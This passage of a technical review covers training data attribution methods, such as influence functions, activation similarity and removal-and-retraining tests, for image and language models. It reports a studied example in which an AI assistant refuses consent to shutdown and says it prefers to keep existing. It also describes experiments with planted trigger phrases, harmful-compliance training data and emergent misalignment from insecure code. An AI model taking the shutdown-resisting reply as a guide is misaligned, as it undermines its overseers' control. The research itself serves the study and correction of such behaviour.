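| Raw inputs, Euclidean distance | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last-layer activations, Euclidean distance | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last-layer activations, cosine | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradients, dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradients, cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Last-layer activations did no better than raw inputs on the subclass test. A network trained only to separate class A from class B can discard the difference between a cat and a frog in the same class before the last layer, so similarity at that layer reflects the network's prediction more than the image's content.

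Influence functions did badly because, as Barshan and colleagues explained, outliers with long gradients rank high for almost any query. Hanawa and colleagues found that examples with extremely long gradients were rare in CIFAR-10, yet influence functions and gradient products selected them almost exclusively, often choosing the same images for queries of different classes. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores length.

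Gradient cosine gets a near-perfect class score because it uses the labels, which activation similarity does not. For logistic regression, gradient cosine is the cosine between the two output errors times the cosine between the two inputs. With two classes, the errors point in the same direction if the examples share a label and in opposite directions if they don't. If the inputs are never negative, the top-ranked example then has to share the query's class. The errors alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so gradient cosine's score of 0.753 there must depend on the rest of the gradient.

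Like Kenny and Keane's agreement score, a same-class example makes an explanation believable without showing that the example influenced the prediction. Even a perfectly accurate influence estimate could fail the identical class test, because the example that helped most may belong to another class. For instance, photographs of dogs helped Koh and Liang's model recognise a fish. Hanawa and colleagues present both class tests as measures of plausibility, and their randomisation test only rules out scores that don't depend on the model.

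### Removing the nearest neighbours

A more direct test is to delete the nearest neighbours and retrain, which Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) did for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*.

To choose a layer, they took 1,000 test images from each dataset, found the nearest training image to each by cosine similarity, and checked whether its label matched the network's prediction. The share of matches rose from 32.8% at the first layer to 88.1% at the last on CIFAR-10, and from 96.2% to 99.8% on MNIST. The last CIFAR-10 layer appears to output the class scores, which would make some of this agreement automatic, but the layer before it matched almost as often, at 87.7%.

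They then took 500 test images, deleted between 1 and 20 of each image's nearest neighbours from the training set, and retrained the network from scratch. They repeated the procedure for 100 test images, this time deleting the training examples that influence functions ranked highest. The table shows how often the predicted class changed.

| Examples removed | CIFAR-10, neighbours | CIFAR-10, influence | MNIST, neighbours | MNIST, influence |
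|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 23% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 19% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 22% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 15 | 23.4% | 19% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 19.5% | 21% | 0.8% | 0% |

A fifth of the predictions on CIFAR-10 changed after a single neighbour was deleted, but retraining itself probably caused most of these changes. Yadav and Chaudhuri don't report retraining on the complete dataset, so we can't tell how many predictions would have changed with nothing removed. Deleting 20 neighbours changed no more predictions than deleting one, which is what we would expect if the deletions had little effect. The average loss on the CIFAR-10 queries also fell after the deletions, by 0.41 when one neighbour was removed, although removing a helpful example should raise it. Perhaps the original network happened to do worse on these images than a typical retrained one.

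The comparison with influence functions is even weaker. To save computation, Yadav and Chaudhuri looked for influential examples among only 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images (2%) and froze every layer except the last. If 20 images in the full training set matter most for a query, a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.4 of them on average. The similar rates in the table therefore don't show that neighbours and influential examples are equally important. Yadav and Chaudhuri suspect that the small sample explains the similarity.

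Ilyas and colleagues ran a better-controlled removal test in their work on datamodels. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the training images closest to it in the last hidden layer, in groups of 10 to 1,280. After removing each group, they trained ten networks on the remaining images and compared their average margin with that of 10,000 networks trained on the full dataset. They repeated the test with the images ranked highest by TracIn and by last-layer influence functions, and with random images of the same class.

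Apart from the datamodels, removing the examples ranked highest by TracIn reduced the margin most. Activation distance came second, so closeness does carry some information about influence. But the datamodels needed far fewer removals than any other score in the comparison to flip a prediction. Cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between units, had about the same effect, so the choice of distance doesn't explain the gap. Random variation between networks doesn't explain it either, since averaging the rankings of up to 1,000 networks made no visible difference. The datamodels did have the advantage of 300,000 training runs.

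The most influential training images, those with the largest positive or negative datamodel weights, consistently looked like the query, but most images that look like the query have little influence. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's million scans are close to the new patient's, and ten of those noticeably changed the prediction. If few of the other scans had any effect, checking the close scans finds influential ones far more often than checking at random, but 99% of the close scans still made no noticeable difference.

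### Finding training data of the same kind

Activation similarity has done much better in tests that only require finding the right kind of training data. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2 and Mistral, each with seven billion parameters. They compared RepSim with three influence estimates: the plain product of gradients, the recursive estimate, and DataInf, which replaces the inverse Hessian with a simple formula.

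In some tasks, the training data fell into five or ten categories, based for example on the emotion in a sentence or the type of arithmetic problem. A method was correct if its top-ranked training example came from the query's category. In another task, 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests were mixed with 230 harmless examples, and the method had to trace a harmful answer to one of the 20. In a further task, the training data contained planted trigger phrases, and the method had to find an example with the same trigger as the query. The table gives the accuracy for Llama-2.

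| Task | RepSim | Best influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 88.5% | 33.2% |
| Grammatical transformations | 100% | 39.0% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 99.0% |
| Harmful examples (20 of 250) | 97.7% | 7.3% |
| Five planted triggers | 100% | 42.6% |

A random choice would find a harmful example 8% of the time. The plain gradient product found one 0.1% of the time and the recursive estimate 0.3%, which suggests that a few harmless examples ranked first for nearly every query. Unusually long gradients would cause this, as they did in the image networks that Hanawa and colleagues studied.

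RepSim's advantage was smaller further down the ranking. With the same mixture of data, harmful examples made up 51% of RepSim's top 20 for Llama-2 and 16% for Mistral, compared with 14% and 11% for the best influence estimates.

Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions generally perform poorly on large language models. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and a possible mismatch between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behaviour. However, the accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the query. Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, so the harmful examples did cause the behaviour as a group. It is less clear that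 a model learns to label a sad sentence mainly from other sad sentences, since it also learns the task, and how to tell sadness from joy, from joyful ones.

The recursive estimate was almost exactly as accurate as the plain gradient product in most tests, so it probably corrected little for curvature. A more accurate method such as EK-FAC might have done better.

### Relevance and the tail-patch score

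*LoRIF* compares relevance and effect for the same model, OLMo-3-7B, and the same 1,000 queries. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each query with its top-ranked training example and scored the example's relevance, giving 1 for an irrelevant example, 3 for one on the same broad topic and 5 for one with a nearly identical task.

They measured effect with the tail-patch score, which comes from the work on TrackStar. With $\theta$ for the finished parameters and $k$ for the number of top-ranked examples in the extra training step, it is

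$$\theta' = \theta - \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i, \qquad \text{tail-patch score} = p(q;\theta') - p(q;\theta)$$

The formula shows a step of plain gradient descent on all $k$ examples together. In the original version, each example gets its own step from the same starting point, and the score is the average of the results. For OLMo-3-7B, $k$ was 8.

| Method | Rise in probability after the extra step | Relevance of the top example (1 to 5) |
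|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.986% | 3.04 |
| LoGra | 0.546% | 2.49 |
| RepSim | 0.144% | 2.83 |

RepSim's examples were more relevant than LoGra's, but training on them raised the probability of the query's text only about a quarter as much. LoRIF did best on both measures, so a method doesn't have to sacrifice relevance to find examples with a larger effect. The judge scored only the first example, while the training step used eight, so the two columns describe slightly different lists. The relevance scores may also reflect biases in the judge.

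The tail-patch score favours gradient methods because, for a small step, the logarithm of the query's probability rises by about

$$\frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_q \cdot g_i$$

Plain products of projected gradients scored 0.411%, less than LoGra and LoRIF, even though the examples with the largest gradient products should do best by this formula. The score therefore doesn't just repeat the formula.

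Because the extra step starts from the finished model, a step on a mislabelled scan that the network has memorised would change almost nothing, even if the original steps on that scan did a lot of damage. But a passage that the model never trained on can get a high score. The test also leaves out opponents, because it uses only the examples at the top of the list. The experimenters chose the step size by hand because the original training settings weren't practical for such large models.

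On GPT2-small, methods with higher linear datamodeling scores mostly had higher tail-patch scores too, but RepSim, which compares activations, departed furthest from this trend. The evidence for the tail-patch score is therefore weakest when it is used to compare activation-based methods with gradient-based ones.

The retraining results for GPT2-small nevertheless support the same conclusion. RepSim had a linear datamodeling score of 0.010, compared with 0.312 for LoGra and 0.394 for EK-FAC. This test is harsh for RepSim, whose users look only at the top-ranked passages, because the score adds up the similarities of all the passages in a random half of the data. Suppose the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the ten nearest passages score 0.4 above the average. Chance differences in which ordinary passages are included would then shift the total by about 24, while including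 or leaving out all ten of the nearest would shift it by only 4, so the total would barely reflect those ten, however much they mattered.

*LoRIF* also describes one training example that both LoGra and LoRIF ranked first for many queries but RepSim did not retrieve. In it, a user asks for a hostile monologue about a protected group, presented as fiction, and the assistant complies after adding a disclaimer. The queries were about other sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a legal case on negligence. RepSim returned examples on the same topics as the queries, but their tail-patch scores were much lower.

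The suggested explanation is that the model learned a general habit of complying while adding a disclaimer, which affects its answers on unrelated topics. If so, the gradient methods found a connection that a search for similar text would miss. But an example with an unusually large gradient would also rank first for many unrelated queries, and the experimenters found this case by searching for examples on which the gradient methods agreed and RepSim differed. Fine-tuning the model again without the example would help decide between these explanations.

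When a model states facts, the most relevant training passages also aren't always the ones that affect it most. Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on a model with eight billion parameters and a pretraining corpus of over 160 billion tokens. BM25, which only compares words, was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had higher tail-patch scores. Influence aligned more closely with stating the fact as models got larger and trained on more text. In Park and colleagues' retraining experiment, removing the abstracts TRAK selected hurt accuracy more than removing those BM25 selected, which suggests that the difference between relevance and effect isn't just a peculiarity of the tail-patch score.

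### How far the methods agree

Most of these experiments compare each method with some standard of correctness. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) instead compared 12 methods with each other in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Each method was based on gradients, the model's internal activity, a separate text-embedding model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, and scored 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset.

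Rank correlations between methods of different kinds were low across model sizes and families. Even methods of the same kind often ranked the documents differently. For example, the rankings from influence functions and plain gradient products had almost no correlation on average.

Schoenegger and Roth also took pairs of documents for a given query and used the difference between one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. Between different kinds, only shared words and text embeddings exceeded 65%, so knowing which document's activations were closer to the query's helped little in predicting which document had the higher gradient score.

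They suggest that two methods can disagree about the overall ranking and still agree about which of two examples matters more, which might explain why different methods often do equally well in applications. But a ranking is nothing more than the order of all its pairs. For each query, their program fits a single weight, so it can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Apart from ties and sampling error, the accuracy is then

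$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{1 + |\tau|}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation for that query. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, and 65% to 0.3 or −0.3. If the accuracy is high and the average correlation is near zero, the correlation must be positive in some cases and negative in others. An engineer would want to know about such reversals, because a reversed list presents opponents as proponents.

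Schoenegger and Roth also read some of the neighbouring examples the methods found. Matching by shared words often paired documents because of standard phrases in their prompts. Activations, gradients and text embeddings sometimes grouped examples by the kind of response, placing a refusal to answer a dangerous question next to a statement of the model's knowledge cutoff date. So activations and gradients can pick up the same feature of the data, even though their overall rankings differ.

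Low agreement is a reason not to use activation similarity as a filter before a more accurate influence estimate. An engineer who computed influence only for the 10,000 closest scans could miss many of the scans with the highest influence scores. Low agreement doesn't show which method is right, and the experiment didn't include retraining without selected documents.

### When similarity is enough

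These results are consistent with each other if influence depends on training error and redundancy as well as similarity. Activation similarity can do very well on a test that counts examples of the right kind, because that test doesn't involve error or redundancy. Both matter a great deal in a removal test. Influence estimates take error into account, but this can put a few badly fitted examples at the top of every list, where they seem irrelevant and may actually be irrelevant.

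Activation similarity is enough when someone wants to find every example of a certain kind and treat them all alike. A developer who finds that a model complies with harmful requests can use one harmful answer to search for similar training examples, then inspect them and delete the bad ones. The same search can find near-copies of a test image in the training set. A doctor can also use it to find comparable patients, as long as the display doesn't present them as the cause of the prediction.

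Activation similarity isn't enough to work out whose data changed a prediction, or how the prediction would change without a particular example. It is also little use for finding wrong labels, where it did barely better than a random order. If the new patient's scan resembles the one the clerk mislabelled, the engineer has a good reason to correct the label. To find out whether the mislabelled scan lowered the new patient's predicted probability of pneumonia, she would have to retrain the network several times without it and compare the results with networks retrained on the full dataset.

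## What influence scores have shown about language models

Researchers have used influence scores to study language models that would take too much compute to retrain. The studies differ in how much retraining they did to support their findings, from none to retraining hundreds of small models.

### Influential text and model size

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC influence functions to four language models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters and scanned at least 10 million pretraining passages for most of their analysis. In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that it will be shut down, and the assistant replies that it does not consent and would prefer to continue existing.

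For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the reply but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passages shared few words with the reply but had similar themes. The most influential was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a computer pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, gives another example in its summary. For a maths word problem, the smaller model's influential passage was unrelated apart from sharing the word "clip", while the larger model's explained the reasoning for a similar problem. Influence also carried over from one language to another more readily in larger models.

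Grosse and colleagues report that influence became more abstract with model size. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) summarises their study as finding that influence reflects surface features instead of meaning, which fits the smallest model but not the trend they report as models grew.

Influence did depend strongly on one feature of form, the order of phrases. A training passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For the prompt "The first president of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington", a passage that mentions the office and then Washington could have a high influence, but one that mentions Washington first would have almost none, even though it states the same fact. A likely reason is that language models learn to predict each word from the words before it,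 so the second passage trains the model to predict the office from the name.

Individual training passages had small effects on the models' output. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. No passage reached 1 for the eight queries whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted, and few exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to an 11% increase in probability. Influence was still uneven, and in the 22-billion-parameter model the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the models usually combine many passages rather than just repeating a few they have memorised.

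None of these findings has been tested by retraining, because Grosse and colleagues checked their scores only against the PBRF. They also expect influence functions to miss larger reorganisations during training. The comparison between model sizes is weaker still, because many of the queries were replies from an assistant built on a larger model than any of the four. The 810-million-parameter model would probably never have written the shutdown reply, so its list may partly reflect how a small model handles unfamiliar text. The published examples also leave out passages in which a few tokens accounted for nearly all the influence. These passages usually looked irrelevant, but nobody knows whether they were errors or real influences.

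### Procedures and facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to ask whether models solve maths problems by recalling answers. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for 40 maths questions and 40 factual questions per model. The maths questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple linear equations.

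Long answers have more room for influence than short ones, so they divided each score by the information in the answer:

$$\text{score per unit of information} = \frac{\text{influence on } \ln p(\text{answer})}{-\ln p(\text{answer})}$$

If an answer has a probability of $e^{-20}$ and a document raises the logarithm of that probability by 0.1, its score is 0.005.

A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with the others, even though the questions used different numbers. For factual questions, a document's influence on one question was a poor predictor of its influence on another. Individual documents also usually had less influence on maths answers than on factual ones.

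Ruis and colleagues then looked for the correct answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, whose questions were more obscure. For the maths questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. A partial search found lower-ranked documents containing answers to some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

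Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learned procedures from documents that carry out similar reasoning. The evidence on slopes fits this well, but the comparison with factual questions is uneven. The slope questions all ask for the same calculation, while the factual questions range from the height of Mount Everest to the opening of a library at Yale. We would therefore expect less overlap between the documents that influence the factual answers, whatever the model had learned. Shared wording could also produce overlap, so they repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the maths problems but needed no reasoning. Most of the correlation disappeared, although they attribute some of the correlation in the real maths questions to the way the steps were formatted.

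The sample also covered only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so it might have missed any rare documents the models relied on for maths. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, partly because the documents they found were so relevant.

The researchers couldn't retrain either model, but they tested the method on smaller fine-tuning tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, removed the 300 most influential documents and fine-tuned it again. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was then 23.05, compared with 22.45 when they chose the documents by plain gradient products and 22.15 when they chose at random. In other tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, removing influential fine-tuning examples lowered accuracy on reasoning and reading questions more than random removal did. These tests support using the scores to find documents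 that matter as a group, but don't directly test the conclusion about pretraining.

### Removing a property from the training data

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that does involve pretraining. They chose a property of sentences, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence in which their filter detected it. They trained one model on the full text and another on the reduced text, then checked whether influence scores from the first model identified the removed sentences.

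Each query was a pair of sentences, a correct one $s^+$ and an incorrect one $s^-$, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept a query only if the full model preferred the correct sentence and the reduced model didn't:

$$p_{\text{full}}(s^+) > p_{\text{full}}(s^-), \qquad p_{\text{reduced}}(s^+) \le p_{\text{reduced}}(s^-)$$

For these queries, there is some reason to think that the full model learned the preference from the removed sentences. They then ranked each training sentence $z$ by how much more it influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one:

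$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property, for the best of three influence methods and the largest amount of training text.

| Property | Example (correct / incorrect) | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
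| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Same format | 26% | Lower |

BM25's perfect score for reflexives is probably due more to the test's design than to the model. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting their BM25 scores amounts to searching for sentences that contain "himself", which are mostly the sentences the filter removed.

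K-FAC was the best influence method for all four grammatical properties, and TrackStar was slightly better for facts. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was consistently the worst. For reflexives and words that need a negative, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked much less well than also using the incorrect sentence. Someone explaining a model's output usually has only that output and may not know what to compare it with.

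### Why facts are hard to trace

Finding two or three relevant sentences out of ten for a fact is far better than chance, though it looks like a poor result. The search covered about five million sentences. Even if 1,000 of them mentioned both Paris and France, only about one in 500 random lists of ten would include any of them.

The scoring was also stricter than the filter. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that named both entities, plus sentences that named only one if that entity was fairly rare. But they counted a retrieved sentence as a hit only if it named both. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named just one entity, and 19% named both. Some of the misses may therefore have been among the sentences whose removal made the model forget the fact.

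Others look more like side effects of the method. About 22% of the top sentences had no verb, such as datelines with a city and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled every gradient to the same length to stop outliers from dominating, as relative influence does. This scaling gives a single mention of a city more weight in a very short text.

It is also uncertain how many of the facts depended on the removed sentences. With the general text, the full model answered correctly on about 113 of the 601 facts that the text covered well enough to test. The reduced model got 52 of these wrong, but it still answered more than half correctly even though every matching sentence had been removed. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 22 facts, so the reduced model must have answered about 30 facts correctly that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such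 gains to the loss of competing answers. For instance, a model may give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic once "Warsaw" no longer competes with it. But they trained each model only once, with the data in a different order, so some of the gains and losses are probably random. If so, some of the 52 facts had no special connection to the removed sentences, and even a perfect method would have failed on them.

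### Indirect evidence for grammar

Sindlinger and colleagues found that many of the "wrong" sentences in their grammar tests were still related to the property being tested. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" might help the model match the pronoun to the subject. They didn't retrain the model without these sentences, but a study from October 2026 ran a very similar experiment.

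Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical phenomena using models with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect sentence, they defined the margin $m = \ln p(s^+) - \ln p(s^-)$ and used the loss

$$\ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

This loss is large when the model prefers the wrong sentence, so difficult pairs affect the influence scores most. Dai and colleagues averaged the loss over hundreds of pairs per phenomenon and ranked all training sentences by their influence on that average.

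They then set aside the direct evidence, which was every sentence that hand-written rules identified as containing the phenomenon. The 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training text, became the indirect evidence. One query was the odd but grammatical sentence "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", which the model had to prefer to the same sentence with "itself". The indirect evidence for it included a sentence about television presenters who "portray themselves". That sentence has a reflexive, but no clause separates the reflexive from its subject, as one does in the query.

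To test whether the indirect evidence mattered, the researchers trained 270 more models, each without one group of sentences, and measured accuracy on pairs they hadn't used for the ranking. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena and all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon typically lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by 11.4 points and on any other by only 0.3.

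Indirect evidence mattered more than direct evidence in the five cases where Dai and colleagues could compare equal amounts of each. Direct evidence made up at most about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, and usually much less. A method that ranks indirect evidence highly would do badly in a test like that of Sindlinger and colleagues, even though it had correctly found text that shaped the model.

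These are among the most convincing retraining results for influence scores in language models, but they apply to groups of 60,000 sentences. They don't show that the scores correctly rank sentences within a group or predict the size of removal's effect. The largest drops also tended to occur on phenomena the models had barely learned. On one type of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for such phenomena, the removal may have changed the model's preferences about the artificial test sentences rather than its knowledge of grammar.

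### Scoring data against a concept

A developer who wants to remove an unwanted trait from a model faces the problem that any one output contains much more than the trait. If the model gives violent advice that also mentions privacy law, the influential examples may include harmless text about law. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the output with a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait. If $v$ is this direction and $a(q)$ is the activation vector for query $q$ at some layer, the strength of the concept is $v \cdot a(q)$, and the score for training example $i$ is

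$$-\,\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot a(q)\big)^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

The minus sign means that a positive score belongs to an example that strengthens the concept when it gets more weight.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, in which half of the examples were bad and the rest harmless. They ranked the examples with each method being compared, removed the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated how "evil" the answers were. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest lowered this rating more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model behave considerably worse than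 training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

The method takes as long as ordinary influence functions, so Kowal and colleagues also derived cheaper versions. If we ignore curvature and the way examples interact through the model's parameters, the score becomes $-v \cdot \nabla_a \ell_i$, where the gradient is now with respect to the activations. This measures whether making the training response more likely would push the activations along $v$. They approximate that push by the difference between the activations for the training response $y_i$ and for the response $y_i'$ that the model would have written itself:

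$$v \cdot \big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big]$$

Dropping the second term leaves $v \cdot a(x_i, y_i)$, which is activation comparison with a concept in place of the query. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds this way, 142 seconds with the difference, and 1,170 seconds with the full method, not counting the time to estimate the curvature.

The versions that need less compute did better than ordinary influence functions when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions, but were unreliable otherwise. For maths problems with deliberate mistakes, plain activation comparison sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made the model worse. It doesn't account for what the model would already have written, so it may pick out text that teaches the model nothing new.

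On a real collection of conversations, though, activation comparison gave the best overall result. Fine-tuning on all the conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but it also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that activation comparison rated safest gave the same instruction score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come simply from training on less data, which keeps the model closer to its safer starting point.

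### Rewriting influential examples

Removing influential examples has worked less well on ordinary fine-tuning data. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models better at declining questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples that were expected to strengthen this behaviour and another 2.5% that were expected to weaken it. They then retrained four models, with one to seven billion parameters, after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight.

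Neither deleting nor reweighting the training examples had a reliable effect. The results varied between models and stages of training, often went in the wrong direction, and were no better than those from changing random examples. Trying other weights didn't help. Influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of these two changes, so this is direct evidence against relying on the scores here. It agrees with the poor results that Li and colleagues reported for language models in 2024.

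Luo and colleagues then kept the same examples but rewrote their responses. Polite refusals to guess made the models decline more often, and confident answers made them decline less often. Rewriting the responses had a much larger effect than deleting the examples or giving them extra weight, and a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

They also selected examples by activation comparison, using a direction that represents unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to encourage answers worked about as well as rewriting the influential ones. Rewriting them to encourage refusals worked less well, probably because many already contained a refusal. The influential examples included more questions that should have had a refusal but didn't, so there was more to change.

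The experiment shows that influence scores can help a developer choose which questions to rewrite. It doesn't show that the scores were accurate, because a new response has a different gradient and the original score can't predict its effect. When Luo and colleagues applied the method to harmful requests, the advantage of using the scores varied between benchmarks. On one, rewriting influential examples to encourage compliance lowered a safety score from 0.841 to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another, the two results were almost equal, at 0.334 and 0.346. Rewriting examples to make the model safer also made it refuse more harmless requests.

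Differences in the data may explain the contrast with Kowal and colleagues' results. Half of their synthetic examples were deliberately bad, so filtering by a good ranking could remove much of the cause at once. In ordinary data, the relevant examples are probably more scattered and redundant.

### Choosing data for pretraining

Developers could also use influence scores to decide what a model should train on next. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should be judged by how well it guides such decisions. They point out that the examples with the most influence in the past aren't necessarily the most useful to add. A document that helped a model learn to multiply may be redundant once the model can do so, and a document that was too advanced at the start may have become useful.

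For this reason, they want researchers to look for properties that explain why certain documents were influential, then test those properties on new text. A ranking applies only to the documents and training run that produced it, but a property such as "contains worked examples" could become a simple filter that works on other collections without further influence calculations.

They describe work by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language as a partial example. Those researchers scored the pretraining data of a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalised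 about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The same tokens also worked for larger models, up to one billion parameters.

Matlin and colleagues consider this incomplete, because all the models trained on the same text and nobody has shown that the method does better than a classifier for toxic words that takes little computation. They propose comparing methods using the same total computation, including what is used to find the property. If training takes 100 units of computation and the influence analysis takes another 20, a developer who uses a simple quality filter should get 120 units, perhaps to train on more text. Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails if properties found through attribution don't do better than such filters on new collections.

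The standard remains a proposal, because the paper reports no experiments. But it is sensible for pretraining, because scoring an entire corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. A filter that needs less computation might be worse at identifying useful documents and still produce a better model if the computation saved is used for more training.

The standard is less suitable for deciding whom to credit or pay for data, which depends on how each contributor's data affected the existing model. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that inaccurate scores could lead to unfair payments or misplaced blame. Contributors may also have an incentive to distort the scores. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that a participant in distributed training can inflate its measured contribution without making the shared model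 less accurate.
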